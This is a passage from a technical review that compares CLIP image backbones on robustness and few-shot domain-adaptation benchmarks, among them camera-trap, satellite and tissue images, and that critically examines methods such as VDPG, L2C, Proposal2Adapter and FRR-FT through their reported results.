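provided that both w and h are at least p. Otherwise it is zero. Take an animal 48 pixels wide and 48 high, about a fifth of the image's width. On average it fills a quarter of one patch's worth in ViT-B/32, meaning that three times out of four no patch shows only the animal. In ViT-B/16 it fills four patches. If a tree trunk hides the left half, the visible part is 24 pixels wide. It can never fill a 32-pixel patch, but it still fills one 16-pixel patch on average.

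Finer patches cost more compute. With n tokens of width d, one layer of a standard vision transformer needs about

$$12nd^2 + 2n^2d$$

multiply-add operations. The first term is for processing each token separately and the second is for comparing every pair of tokens. Over the whole image encoder, this comes to about 4.4 billion operations per image for ViT-B/32 and 17.6 billion for ViT-B/16. Patches of 8 pixels would take about 78 billion, slightly more than another fourfold increase, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens.

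The extra compute does not always improve accuracy. *Effect of Patch Size on Fine-Tuning Vision Transformers* (2026) studied medical images and did not use CLIP. On one dataset, it reports accuracies of 77.2 percent with 32-pixel patches, 77.0 with 16, 75.8 with 8 and 77.8 with 4, while compute rose more than fiftyfold over that range.

### Detail or computation

ViT-B/16 also does four times as much computation per image, so its advantage does not necessarily come from processing finer detail. The OpenCLIP power law for compute would predict about two thirds of the gain on the variants from the extra training compute alone.

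CIFAR-100, a set of photos 32 pixels wide, helps to separate the two explanations. When such a photo is enlarged to 224 pixels, it gains no detail, and a 32-pixel patch covers only about 21 of the original pixels, whose colour values easily fit into one token. Although the coarser patches therefore need not lose any detail, Radford and colleagues measured a zero-shot accuracy of 65.1 percent for ViT-B/32 and 68.7 percent for ViT-B/16. The difference could come from ViT-B/16's extra computation or from the finer grid over which its attention works.

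ViT-L/14 offers another test, because each patch covers less of the scene at 336 pixels than at the standard 224. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was 77.9 percent at 224 pixels and 77.5 at 336, as expected if the larger input adds no detail. ImageNet photos do contain more detail, and on them *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen et al., 2025) measured 75.0 percent at 224 pixels and 76.3 at 336. This fits the idea that detail matters, but the gain is small and the 336-pixel model also had an extra pass of training.

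CNS-Bench itself measures robustness to shifts of increasing strength. Dünkel and colleagues used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and then added 14 kinds of shift, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style, at five strengths. They tested more than 40 classifiers, including six OpenAI CLIP models (accuracies in percent):

| Backbone | ImageNet | Generated images, no shift | Generated images, strongest shift | Drop in points |
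|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.0 | 81 | 67 | 14 |
| ResNet-101 | 58.0 | 86 | 74 | 12 |
| ViT-B/32 | 62.6 | 87 | 77 | 10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.7 | 87 | 81 | 6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.0 | 87 | 82 | 5 |
| ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels | 76.3 | 88 | 83 | 5 |

ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 are equally accurate without a shift, but under the strongest shift ViT-B/32 loses 10 points and ViT-B/16 loses 6. ViT-L/14, with 3.5 times the parameters, loses only one point less than ViT-B/16, and raising its resolution doesn't reduce the loss further. These results appear to strongly support the importance of patch size up to a point, but the way the benchmark was filtered may have favoured ViT-B/16. Dünkel and colleagues removed generated images that no longer resembled their class, using a filter that relied partly on CLIP. They name ViT-B/16 as the CLIP model they used to prepare the images for calibrating the filter.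 If the filter also used ViT-B/16, it may have removed some of the images that ViT-B/16 would have misclassified. The benchmark is also a poor test of small objects, because the generator's prompt asked only for a picture of the class, so the object is probably large in most images.

Other results on patch size and resolution are mixed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) counts the errors that backgrounds cause when CLIP models classify altered images. Among models trained on DataComp pairs, ViT-B/16 made fewer such errors than ViT-B/32 under nearly all alterations. But *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025), which measures errors on artificially corrupted images, found ViT-B/16 more robust in three domains and ViT-B/32 more robust in three others. In all six, the more robust model was also more accurate on clean images. The study contains contradictory statements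 about whether the 336-pixel ViT-L/14 is more or less robust than the standard one, so it does not settle the effect of resolution.

### Test-time adaptation and the patch grid

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, were surprised to find ViT-B/32 clearly weaker than ViT-B/16 despite having nearly the same number of parameters. They studied methods that adapt a model, or just its predictions, to the unlabelled images it receives in use. Without adaptation, ViT-B/32 scored 29.5 percent on ImageNet-A and ViT-B/16 scored 47.9 percent. The most effective of more than 20 methods raised these scores to 39.8 and 58.4 percent. The gap stayed at about 18 points, and the adapted ViT-B/32 was still less accurate than the unadapted ViT-B/16.

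Huang and colleagues suggest that a 14 × 14 grid of patches captures local details that a 7 × 7 grid misses, but they did not test this. None of their experiments changed the grid while holding computation fixed, and ImageNet-A is the only dataset on which they report results for ViT-B/32.

Their results still allow an indirect check. One of the methods, ZERO, classifies many altered copies of an image and combines the most confident predictions, without changing the model. Such copies usually include random crops, which enlarge part of the picture and spread a small object over more patches. If small objects caused most of ViT-B/32's errors, ZERO should help that model more than ViT-B/16, but it improved both by about 8 points. This is only weak evidence against the small-object explanation, because the copies also differ from the original in other ways and a crop can miss the object.

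### ResNets against transformers

*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) concludes that vision transformers are generally more robust than ResNets. It compares CLIP's ViT-B/16 with ResNet-50, and ViT-L/14 with RN50x64, as models of similar size. The first pair is poorly matched because ViT-B/16 has more than twice as many parameters as ResNet-50. In the second pair, the ResNet used more training compute. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), RN50x64 trained for 18 days on 592 graphics processors, while ViT-L/14 trained for 12 days on 256.

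ViT-B/32 and ResNet-101 have similar average accuracy on the five variants. In CNS-Bench, ViT-B/32 loses 10 points under the strongest shift and ResNet-101 loses 12. On ImageNet-A, Huang and colleagues found them about one point apart. A transformer with 32-pixel patches is therefore hardly more robust than a ResNet, and the clear advantage appears only with 16-pixel patches. Fine detail at the input may not be enough for robustness, since a ResNet starts with a fine grid but shrinks it to 7 × 7 by its last layers.

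The architecture ranking in the main text of CNS-Bench covers models trained on ImageNet labels, so it does not directly apply to CLIP. The ranking also depends heavily on the training method, since a standard ViT-B/16 came last of the five architectures while DeiT3, essentially the same network with a newer training recipe, came second.

### CLIMP and the claim that architecture can outweigh data

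VMamba, which does not use attention, came first in that ranking. It is based on Mamba, a network that reads tokens in sequence and keeps a running memory instead of comparing every pair. For images, VMamba scans the patches along four paths. In *CLIMP*, Shabtay, Zimerman and colleagues (2026) built a CLIP-style model with VMamba as the image encoder and a Mamba language model as the text encoder. They trained it and several transformer models on the same 12 million image-text pairs, with image encoders of about 86 million parameters each.

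The better of two CLIMP versions averaged 35.2 percent on five ImageNet variants. The best transformer, a ViT-B/16 with a newer way of encoding patch positions (RoPE), averaged 33.2 percent, and a plain ViT-B/16 averaged 27.2 percent. The 6-point gap between the two transformers is larger than CLIMP's 2-point lead over the better one.

Shabtay and colleagues claim that architecture can outweigh data scale for robustness. Their evidence is ImageNet-O, where CLIMP scored up to 49.8 percent and a ViT-B/16 trained on 167 times as much data scored 42.3. But ImageNet-O contains objects from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes and was designed to test whether models can detect unfamiliar objects. It is not one of the five variants in the table above, and the CLIMP study uses it in place of ObjectNet. On the other four sets, more data clearly outweighs architecture. The ViT-B/16 that Cherti and colleagues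 trained on 2 billion pairs beats the CLIMP version with the best ImageNet-O score by 23 to 34 points on these sets. On ImageNet-R, for example, it scores 80.6 percent to CLIMP's 46.6.

CLIMP's lead over the RoPE transformer also shrinks without ImageNet-O, to about 32.0 percent against 31.5. The comparison does not isolate the image encoder, because the transformer models used a different text encoder, LLaMA. Shabtay and colleagues swapped the text encoders in a separate test on 28 classification datasets. With LLaMA, VMamba averaged 26.1 percent and the RoPE transformer 27.3. With the first version of Mamba as the text encoder, VMamba led by 29.6 to 28.1, and with the second it trailed by half a point.

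## Frozen CLIP on wildlife, satellite and medical images: ViT-B/16 against ViT-L/14

Zero-shot CLIP is inaccurate on specialised images such as camera-trap photos, so users usually do some training on labelled examples. One option is to keep the backbone frozen and train small modules on its output. Performance can then depend heavily on the backbone. VDPG, a method of this kind, scores 46.5 in macro F1 on images from iWildCam's new cameras with ViT-L/14 but only 30.1 with ViT-B/16, slightly less than an ordinary ResNet-50 with no CLIP pretraining.

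### Adapting to a new camera from 16 photos

VDPG is a method for few-shot test-time domain adaptation. A domain here is a set of images with a common origin, such as one camera trap in iWildCam or one year in FMoW. The model trains on labelled images from many source domains. For each new domain, it adapts once using a few unlabelled images (16 in VDPG), without access to the training data, and then classifies all the other images from that domain. Koh and colleagues consider test-time adaptation a good fit for camera traps, because training a separate model for every new camera may be infeasible.

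Sixteen unlabelled photos show the vegetation, lighting and camera angle at the new site, which may help the model tell an ocelot from its surroundings, although the model cannot learn what an ocelot looks like from these photos alone.

Chi, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting to Distribution Shift by Visual Domain Prompt Generation*, introduced VDPG, short for Visual Domain Prompt Generator. It treats the CLIP image encoder as a black box and uses only its output, which is one vector per patch and one for the whole image. For a new camera, VDPG works as follows:

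1. The frozen encoder turns each of the 16 photos into its vectors.
2. A generator condenses these vectors into a "domain prompt", which is a set of vectors describing the camera (not a text).
3. For each photo to be classified, a guidance module combines the domain prompt with the photo's own frozen vectors, and a small network then predicts the species.

The generator relies on a "knowledge bank" of vectors learned in training, 100 of them for iWildCam and 5 for FMoW. With the bank vectors as the rows of B and the vectors of photo i as the rows of $E_i$, the domain prompt is

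$$P=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(BW_Q)(E_iW_K)^{\top}}{\sqrt{h}}\right)E_iW_V .$$

The W matrices are learned, and h is their output width. For each bank vector, the softmax gives every patch of the photo a weight, and the generator takes the weighted sum of the patch vectors. One bank vector might come to pick out foliage and another darkness, although the method does not assign these roles. Averaging over the 16 photos gives one prompt for the camera.

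Training imitates this situation by drawing one source camera at each step, building a prompt from 16 of its photos and measuring the error on 48 other photos from the same camera, whose labels are known. The updates change the bank, the generator and the guidance module but never CLIP. Two more loss terms keep the bank vectors different from one another and make prompts from the same camera more alike than prompts from different cameras.

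### The gap with VDPG

Chi and colleagues tested VDPG on iWildCam, FMoW, Camelyon17, PovertyMap and DomainNet. In Camelyon17, the model classifies images of tissue as tumour or not, and the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training set. In PovertyMap, it estimates a region's wealth from satellite images of countries it was not trained on. DomainNet has 569,000 images of 345 kinds of everyday object in six styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photos and sketches). The model trains on five styles and is tested on the sixth.

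The 2024 paper has results for ViT-L/14 on all five benchmarks and for ViT-B/16 on DomainNet. The other ViT-B/16 scores come from *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Chi, Gu and colleagues, 2025), for which many of the same researchers reran VDPG with its official code. The table also has two methods based on convolutional networks (CNNs): plain training on all the labelled images, and MABN, which trains a CNN and then adjusts its normalisation layers to each new domain.

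| Benchmark | Measure | VDPG, ViT-L/14 | VDPG, ViT-B/16 | Relative loss | Plain CNN | MABN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | macro F1 | 46.5 | 30.1 | 35% | 31.0 | 38.3 |
| iWildCam | accuracy | 78.8 | 71.4 | 9% | 71.6 | 78.4 |
| FMoW | worst-region accuracy | 46.4 | 37.8 | 19% | 32.3 | 36.6 |
| FMoW | average accuracy | 61.9 | 52.7 | 15% | 53.0 | 53.2 |
| Camelyon17 | accuracy | 96.0 | 93.2 | 3% | 70.3 | 92.4 |
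| PovertyMap | worst-group correlation | 0.51 | 0.38 | 25% | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| DomainNet | average accuracy | 65.2 | 59.8 | 8% | 40.9 | 45.5 |

The gap on iWildCam is far too large to be chance, since macro F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.3 across runs with either backbone. The gap is also much larger in macro F1 than in accuracy, so the smaller backbone probably does worse mainly on rare species. The most common class in iWildCam has about 3,500 times as many images as the least common.

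Relative loss makes the Camelyon17 gap look trivial because both scores are close to 100 percent. ViT-B/16 has an error rate of 6.8 percent and ViT-L/14 has one of 4.0 percent, so the smaller backbone makes 70 percent more errors. The odds of a correct answer on Camelyon17 are 1.75 times as high with ViT-L/14, compared with 1.4 times for FMoW's worst region and 1.3 times for DomainNet. Measured by odds, the backbones differ more on tissue images than on satellite images.

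ViT-B/16 compares worst with CNNs on iWildCam's camera-trap images, where VDPG with this backbone has about the same macro F1 as a plain ResNet-50 and MABN scores 8 points higher. However, VDPG with ViT-B/16 beats both CNN methods on FMoW's worst region and, by a wide margin, on DomainNet. On Camelyon17 it is far ahead of plain training and about level with MABN. The PovertyMap comparison is unequal because the images have eight colour and infrared channels and CLIP can only take three. The frozen ViT-B/16 is therefore not a poor backbone in general, and its very low score on iWildCam needs a more specific explanation.

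On DomainNet, ViT-B/16 scores 57.1 percent zero-shot and ViT-L/14 scores 63.8. Adaptation with VDPG narrows the gap from 6.7 points to 5.4. The remaining gap is smallest on photos, at 3.5 points, and largest on sketches, at 6.6.

### Do the frozen features lack what the task needs?

The 2025 paper describes ViT-B/16 as a "less robust backbone" and explains its poor results by a lack of knowledge specific to the dataset. CLIP did not train on these datasets, so its image vectors may omit details that the task requires, and VDPG only has access to those vectors. In terms of information theory, if X is an image, Y its label and f the frozen encoder, then

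$$I(Y; f(X)) \le I(Y; X),$$

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the encoder discards the pattern on a cat's coat, no module that works on the encoder's output can bring it back.

This inequality holds for every encoder, so the question is how much these two actually discard. For ViT-L/14, the answer seems to be not much. In the 2024 study, Chi and colleagues trained several modules on its frozen vectors and measured macro F1 on iWildCam's training cameras (ID) and new cameras (OOD):

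| Trained on top of frozen ViT-L/14 | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 47.2 | 38.7 |
| Guidance module without a domain prompt | 49.7 | 39.6 |
| Full VDPG architecture, images from all cameras mixed | 47.0 | 32.4 |
| Full VDPG architecture, trained one camera at a time | 54.5 | 43.6 |
| The same with the two further loss terms | 58.9 | 45.5 |
| The same with extra unlabelled photos | 60.2 | 46.5 |

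A linear classifier, also called a linear probe, can only weight and add the entries of a vector. Using the frozen vectors of ViT-L/14, it scores 38.7 on new cameras without adapting to them, which is 83 percent of VDPG's final score. This is level with MABN and almost 8 points above a ResNet-50 with every weight trained on the task. So the frozen vectors contain most of the information VDPG uses to recognise the animals, in a form that a linear classifier can use.

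Neither paper reports the same linear probe for ViT-B/16, which would be the most direct check of the explanation. A score of about 30 would suggest that the smaller backbone's vectors are the problem, while a much higher score would mean that VDPG makes poor use of them. The second possibility is realistic because, with ordinary training, the full VDPG architecture scored 32.4 on ViT-L/14, 6 points less than the linear probe on the same vectors. The added modules can therefore lose information that the backbone provides, and 30.1 may underestimate what frozen ViT-B/16 can support.

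The domain prompt accounts for part of ViT-L/14's score. When Chi and colleagues replaced the prompt in the trained model, macro F1 fell from 46.5 to 37.1 with zeros and to 24.5 with random vectors. These drops overstate the prompt's benefit, since a model that has learned to rely on a prompt will do badly with a meaningless one. The guidance module trained without a prompt is a fairer comparison, and it scores 7 points below the full method. Some of that gap comes from the extra unlabelled photos and the different training procedure.

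### L2C and a side network that reads the image

To supply what the frozen vectors might lack, the 2025 paper introduced L2C (Learning to Complement). It adds a side network that reads the image itself. This is a small vision transformer, with three layers for iWildCam, six for FMoW and one for Camelyon17. Its output C(x) is added to CLIP's output I(x) after a weighting step:

$$\tilde I(x) = I(x) + \big(1-\mathrm{softmax}(C(x)\cdot I(x))\big)\cdot C(x).$$

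The softmax is large where the side network's output resembles CLIP's. Subtracting it from 1 gives this overlap less weight, which encourages the side network to learn what CLIP does not already provide.

Unlike VDPG, L2C also uses CLIP's text vectors for the class names. From a list of prompt templates, it keeps those that spread the class vectors furthest apart. For iWildCam it keeps 11 of 80, including "a blurry photo of the [species]" and "a dark photo of the [species]". After this selection the text encoder is no longer needed. A small trained module then separates the class vectors further.

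To adapt to a new camera, L2C passes the patches of all 16 photos through the side network together, along with one learned token that gathers information from all of them. It compares this token with a set of learned vectors, much like VDPG's knowledge bank, to form a domain prompt. Attention layers use the prompt to adjust the image and class vectors, and L2C predicts the class whose vector is most similar to the image's.

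L2C improves the smaller backbone on all five benchmarks, but it also improves the larger one:

| Benchmark and measure | L2C, ViT-B/16 | L2C, ViT-L/14 | Gap with VDPG | Gap with L2C | Share of the gap remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 35.2 | 48.6 | 16.4 | 13.4 | 82% |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 40.9 | 46.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 67% |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 94.2 | 96.1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 68% |
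| PovertyMap, worst-group correlation | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 46% |
| DomainNet, average accuracy | 61.2 | 67.4 | 5.4 | 6.2 | 115% |

On the four WILDS benchmarks, the side network helps ViT-B/16 more than ViT-L/14, which would be expected if the smaller backbone's vectors lacked more of the useful information. The gains for ViT-L/14 on FMoW and Camelyon17 are within the variation between runs. On DomainNet, however, the larger backbone gains more. On the camera-trap benchmark, iWildCam, most of the gap between the backbones remains. ViT-B/16 with L2C scores 3.5 points less there than a linear classifier on frozen ViT-L/14, although that classifier uses neither a side network nor photos from the new camera.

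It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from processing the image. Chi and colleagues added the parts of L2C to ViT-B/16 one at a time. The side network alone reached a macro F1 of 22.8 on iWildCam, well below VDPG's 30.1. Refining and selecting the text vectors raised it to 26.9, the weighting step to 32.9, and the extra loss for the class vectors to 33.2. The complete method, with its domain prompt, reached 35.2. Chi and colleagues credit the side network with a gain of 13.1 points over zero-shot CLIP, but that step also introduces training on labelled photos, which would have given any trained classifier some gain.

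The number of trainable parameters does not explain L2C's advantage on iWildCam, since L2C with ViT-B/16 trains 27.9 million, fewer than VDPG's 32.1 million. Parameter count might contribute on FMoW, where the six-layer side network brings L2C to 49.2 million.

### What changes along with the backbone

OpenAI trained both backbones on the same data, so pretraining data does not explain the gap between them. But the two differ in parameter count, depth and patch size all at once, and ViT-L/14's vectors are a third longer. Longer vectors alone could help, because they give a classifier more dimensions in which to separate 182 classes.

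The trained modules also grow with the backbone, since both methods match them to the length of its vectors. One transformer layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, which is 7.1 million at ViT-B/16's width and 12.6 million at ViT-L/14's. A three-layer side network is therefore about 1.8 times as large on ViT-L/14 as on ViT-B/16. Because the frozen vectors and the size of the trained modules both change with the backbone, the comparison cannot show how much each contributes to ViT-L/14's lead.

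The rerun of VDPG on ViT-B/16 raises further doubts about the exact size of the gap. VDPG's sampling settings were originally chosen with ViT-L/14 on iWildCam's validation set and may not suit a smaller backbone. The original score of 46.5 also includes 1 point from preliminary training on extra unlabelled photos. If the rerun skipped this training, about 1 point of the 16-point gap is not due to the backbone. When a method is rerun as a baseline for a new one, it also usually gets less tuning than the new one.

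These results show that ViT-B/16 is less accurate than ViT-L/14 on shifted images, but they don't establish that it is a "less robust backbone". Measuring its effective robustness would also require its in-distribution (ID) scores. VDPG with ViT-L/14 has a macro F1 of 60.2 on the training cameras and 46.5 on new ones. Neither paper gives an ID score for ViT-B/16, which might be just as far behind on the training cameras.

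### Odd zero-shot scores

The 2025 paper also lists zero-shot scores for both backbones, and some of them favour the smaller one:

| Benchmark and measure | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 9.7 | 1.0 |
| iWildCam, accuracy | 14.9 | 28.7 |
| FMoW, worst-region accuracy | 14.5 | 13.3 |
| FMoW, average accuracy | 16.3 | 21.1 |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 50.1 | 64.2 |

On iWildCam, ViT-L/14 has almost twice the accuracy of ViT-B/16 but a macro F1 close to zero. A model that assigns nearly every photo to one common class would produce this pattern. For example, if 29 percent of the photos are empty and a model labels every photo "empty", its accuracy is 29 percent. Its F1 score is 45 percent for the empty class and zero for every species, so its macro F1 over 100 classes is below 1 percent.

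The likely cause is the text prompts. The ViT-L/14 scores for iWildCam and FMoW also appear in the 2024 paper, which used the bare category name as the prompt. iWildCam's own names for its animals are mostly scientific, such as *Tayassu pecari* for the white-lipped peccary, and are presumably rare in web captions. The ViT-B/16 scores first appear in the 2025 paper, which used lists of templates, so the two backbones may not have received the same texts. Reid, Chi and colleagues (2026) specify that they used English names for iWildCam in *DA-MergeLoRA*, a later study of adaptation with ViT-B/16.

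On DomainNet, which has everyday class names, adding "a photo of" raised ViT-L/14's zero-shot accuracy only from 63.8 to 64.4 percent, so leaving those words out can't explain much by itself. The class names are a more likely cause of the low zero-shot score on iWildCam. The image vectors aren't the cause, because a linear classifier trained on the same frozen ViT-L/14 raises macro F1 from 1.0 to 38.7.

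The other scores are hardly more informative. Camelyon17 has two classes, so ViT-B/16's 50.1 percent is about what guessing would achieve if the classes are balanced. The 2024 study omitted zero-shot results for this dataset on the grounds that its category names have no meaning, and the 2025 study used prompts written partly with ChatGPT. On FMoW, ViT-L/14 is 5 points better on average and 1 point worse in the worst region, but another prompt could easily reverse that 1-point difference. One of the two templates that L2C selected for FMoW describes every image as an aerial photo "in oceania". None of these scores is good evidence that either backbone is more robust.

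### Adapting the inside of the encoder

VDPG and L2C leave all of CLIP's internal processing unchanged. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) also keeps the original weights fixed, but it adds a small trained correction to some of the weight matrices, which changes how the encoder processes images from its early layers on.

Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen (2026), in *Proposal2Adapter*, trained a network that produces such a correction from 16 unlabelled photos. It condenses the frozen encoder's vector for photo i into a code $c_i$ of 128 numbers, from which it computes two thin matrices U and V. Their product is a correction to one of the encoder's weight matrices:

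$$M(c_i)=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,U(c_i)\,V(c_i)^{\top}.$$

U and V each have r = 16 columns, and α is a fixed scale. The method averages either the 16 corrections or the 16 codes to get one correction per camera. Averaging the corrections preserves information about how the photos differ, while averaging the codes gives a simpler correction.

The photos from the new camera clearly affect the result. When Kamakshidasan and colleagues built the correction from another camera's photos, macro F1 with ViT-B/16 fell by more than 20 points. As with VDPG's replaced prompts, part of this drop comes from adding a misleading input rather than losing a helpful one. The method kept about 97 percent of its 16-photo score with four photos from the right camera, and about 87 percent with one.

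The gap between the backbones is much smaller for this method than for VDPG and L2C. The table shows macro F1 on iWildCam's new cameras, with gaps calculated before rounding. In the last two rows, training included another 1,264 cameras whose labels the benchmark normally hides.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VDPG | 30.1 | 46.5 | 16.4 |
| L2C | 35.2 | 48.6 | 13.4 |
| Proposal2Adapter, averaged corrections | 37.8 | 44.9 | 7.0 |
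| Proposal2Adapter, averaged codes | 39.2 | 44.4 | 5.2 |
| Averaged corrections, more cameras | 44.4 | 49.3 | 4.9 |
| Averaged codes, more cameras | 43.6 | 49.0 | 5.5 |

The gap between the two backbones is narrower than with VDPG, mainly because ViT-B/16 improves by 8 to 9 points. This fits the idea that methods that use only the encoder's output particularly disadvantage the smaller backbone. The gap was similar, at 5.9 points, when Kamakshidasan and colleagues instead trained all the image encoder's weights.

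Compared with L2C, however, at least half of the narrowing comes from a lower score for ViT-L/14. Kamakshidasan and colleagues did not tune the version with averaged codes separately for the larger backbone, so its score there might rise with tuning. The best scores without the hidden labels are 39.2 for ViT-B/16 and 48.6 for ViT-L/14, a gap of 9.4 points. A frozen ViT-B/16 can do much better on camera traps than VDPG's results suggested, but no method here raises its score to that of ViT-L/14 when both train on the same cameras.

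Training on more labelled cameras can help as much as using a larger backbone. With averaged corrections, ViT-B/16 scored 26.5 when trained on 53 randomly chosen cameras, 37.8 with 212, and 44.4 with the additional 1,264, which is about what ViT-L/14 scored with 212. But the extra cameras also helped ViT-L/14. The gap between the two backbones shrank from 7.0 to 4.9 points with averaged corrections and stayed about the same with averaged codes, so more labels from the task did not reliably make up for a smaller backbone.

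On tissue images, the right method may close the gap between ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. Reid and colleagues trained a separate LoRA correction for each source domain (or group of cameras, in iWildCam) and a network that blends the corrections to suit a new domain, using 16 unlabelled images from it. With ViT-B/16 they reached 96.9 percent on Camelyon17, above the 96.1 percent of L2C with ViT-L/14. They did not test their method with ViT-L/14, which might have gained too. On DomainNet their 62.4 percent is 5 points below L2C with ViT-L/14, and on iWildCam their macro F1 of 33.6 is below L2C's with ViT-B/16.

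On FMoW, Reid and colleagues' method with ViT-B/16 also scored higher in the worst region than L2C with ViT-L/14, by 52.3 to 46.7 percent. But the 52.3 percent figure may not be comparable with the others. It is only 5 points below the method's average accuracy of 57.6 percent, whereas the gap for VDPG and L2C is 14 to 16 points with either backbone. Reid and colleagues' baseline of a single LoRA correction for all source domains scored 51.0 percent in the worst region. Kamakshidasan and colleagues measured 39.5 percent for a similar baseline, although the two baselines' average accuracies differ by only 2 points. The two groups may have calculated worst-region accuracy differently. Average accuracy is less open to this problem, and on that measure L2C with ViT-L/14 leads Reid and colleagues' method by 61.4 to 57.6 percent.

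## Fine-tuned CLIP on camera-trap and satellite images

Fine-tuning the whole image encoder improves ViT-B/16 on camera traps, but ViT-L/14 stays ahead even when frozen. Fine-tuning should help a small backbone most if its main weakness is that its frozen vectors leave out details the task needs. In *AutoFT*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-B/16 on iWildCam and got a macro F1 of 35.0 on new cameras. Chi and colleagues had reached 38.7 with a linear classifier on a frozen ViT-L/14.

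Choi and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the frozen ViT-B/16, a test that the VDPG and L2C papers don't include. It scored 31.1, which is 7.6 points lower than the linear classifier on ViT-L/14. The smaller backbone's vectors therefore seem to hold less usable information about animals at new sites. VDPG's score of 30.1 with ViT-B/16 was no better than the linear classifier's. Fine-tuning the whole encoder makes up about half of the 7.6-point difference. It helps more on FMoW, where it raises worst-region accuracy from 30.5 to 39.2 percent.

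### FRR-FT on four backbones

Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025) published the widest comparison of fine-tuned backbones on these two benchmarks in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*. They fine-tuned CLIP's ResNet-50, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14 with eight methods, including their own, FRR-FT (functional regularization robust fine-tuning).

FRR-FT is meant to limit the accuracy that fine-tuning on ImageNet costs on its variants, which was 2 to 5 points for these four backbones. It keeps the model's outputs close to those of the pretrained model on images unlike the training images. Since real images of that kind are not available during training, it makes substitutes by randomly altering the training images. With $f_0$ for the pretrained model, $f_\theta$ for the model in training, and $\tilde x_i$ for an altered copy of image $x_i$, the loss is

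$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|f_\theta(\tilde x_i)-f_0(\tilde x_i)\big|^2+\frac{\lambda_2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i)\,\|\,f_\theta(\tilde x_i)\big).$$

$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The squared term penalises outputs that move away from the pretrained model's. The KL term, a measure of how much two sets of predicted probabilities differ, penalises predictions that change when the image is altered. The two λ values set the strength of the penalties.

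The table shows macro F1 on iWildCam:

| Backbone | Zero-shot, new cameras | Plain fine-tuning, training cameras | Plain fine-tuning, new cameras | FRR-FT, training cameras | FRR-FT, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 6.2 | 23.1 | 15.4 | 45.9 | 29.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 7.3 | 29.6 | 20.4 | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 11.0 | 32.8 | 22.3 | 51.7 | 39.3 |
| ViT-L/14 | 12.1 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 55.1 | 43.4 |

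After plain fine-tuning, ViT-L/14 scores 23 points higher than ViT-B/16 on new cameras. With FRR-FT the gap shrinks to 4 points, because the three smaller backbones gain 12 to 17 points and ViT-L/14 loses 2. Moving from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 then raises the score by 7 points, more than moving from ViT-B/16 to ViT-L/14 does, even though ViT-B/16 has no more parameters than ViT-B/32.

ViT-L/14's remaining lead seems to come from rare species. With FRR-FT, ViT-L/14 gets 77.8 percent accuracy on new cameras and ViT-B/16 gets 78.3 percent, so the smaller backbone is just as good when every photo counts equally.

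In the zero-shot column, ViT-L/14 scores slightly higher than ViT-B/16. This supports the explanation that unsuitable text prompts caused ViT-L/14's macro F1 of only 1.0 in the frozen-backbone results.

### Why the 23-point gap is too large

The gap after plain fine-tuning is probably due more to how Yuan and colleagues trained the small models than to the models themselves. Their ViT-B/16 scored 22.3 on new cameras, far below the 35.0 that Choi and colleagues measured for plain fine-tuning of the same backbone. The test images do not explain this difference, since the two groups' zero-shot scores for ViT-B/16 agree to within about 0.1 points on both the training cameras and the new ones. Yuan and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP ResNet-50 also scored about half as much as the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in the WILDS baseline (15.4 against 31.0).

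The ViT-L/14 results, which appear only in the study's appendix, are unusual. After plain fine-tuning, ViT-L/14 was 76 percent accurate on both the training cameras and the new ones, while the smaller backbones were 4 to 5 points less accurate on the new cameras. With FRR-FT, ViT-L/14 was less accurate on the training cameras than ResNet-50 (77.4 against 81.1 percent). The large backbone may have been trained differently from the others. The study also lists 201,399 training photos from 323 cameras, whereas the benchmark's training set has 129,809 photos from 243.

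The gap after plain fine-tuning falls to about 10 points if the low ViT-B/16 score is replaced with Choi and colleagues' score of 35.0. Kamakshidasan and colleagues trained both backbones in full under the same protocol and found a gap of 5.9 points. This is the cleanest estimate because both scores come from the same group.

A weak baseline would also explain why FRR-FT helps the small backbones so much. When Yuan and colleagues tested the two penalties separately on ViT-B/16, accuracy on new cameras rose from 64.1 percent to 75.7 with the squared term alone, to 77.0 with the KL term alone, and to 78.3 with both. The KL term does not use the pretrained model, so most of the gain does not require staying close to that model and may come from training on altered copies of the photos.

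For ViT-L/14, only one of the seven alternatives to plain fine-tuning improved macro F1 on new cameras, and by just 0.6 points. Penalizing changes to the weights lowered macro F1 from 45.4 to 35.2. The pretrained model scores 12 on iWildCam, so keeping the backbone close to its starting point can prevent the model from learning the task. Such penalties make sense for ImageNet, where zero-shot CLIP is already good.

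### Satellite images

The results of Yuan and colleagues on FMoW are more consistent. They report average accuracy (in percent) instead of worst-region accuracy:

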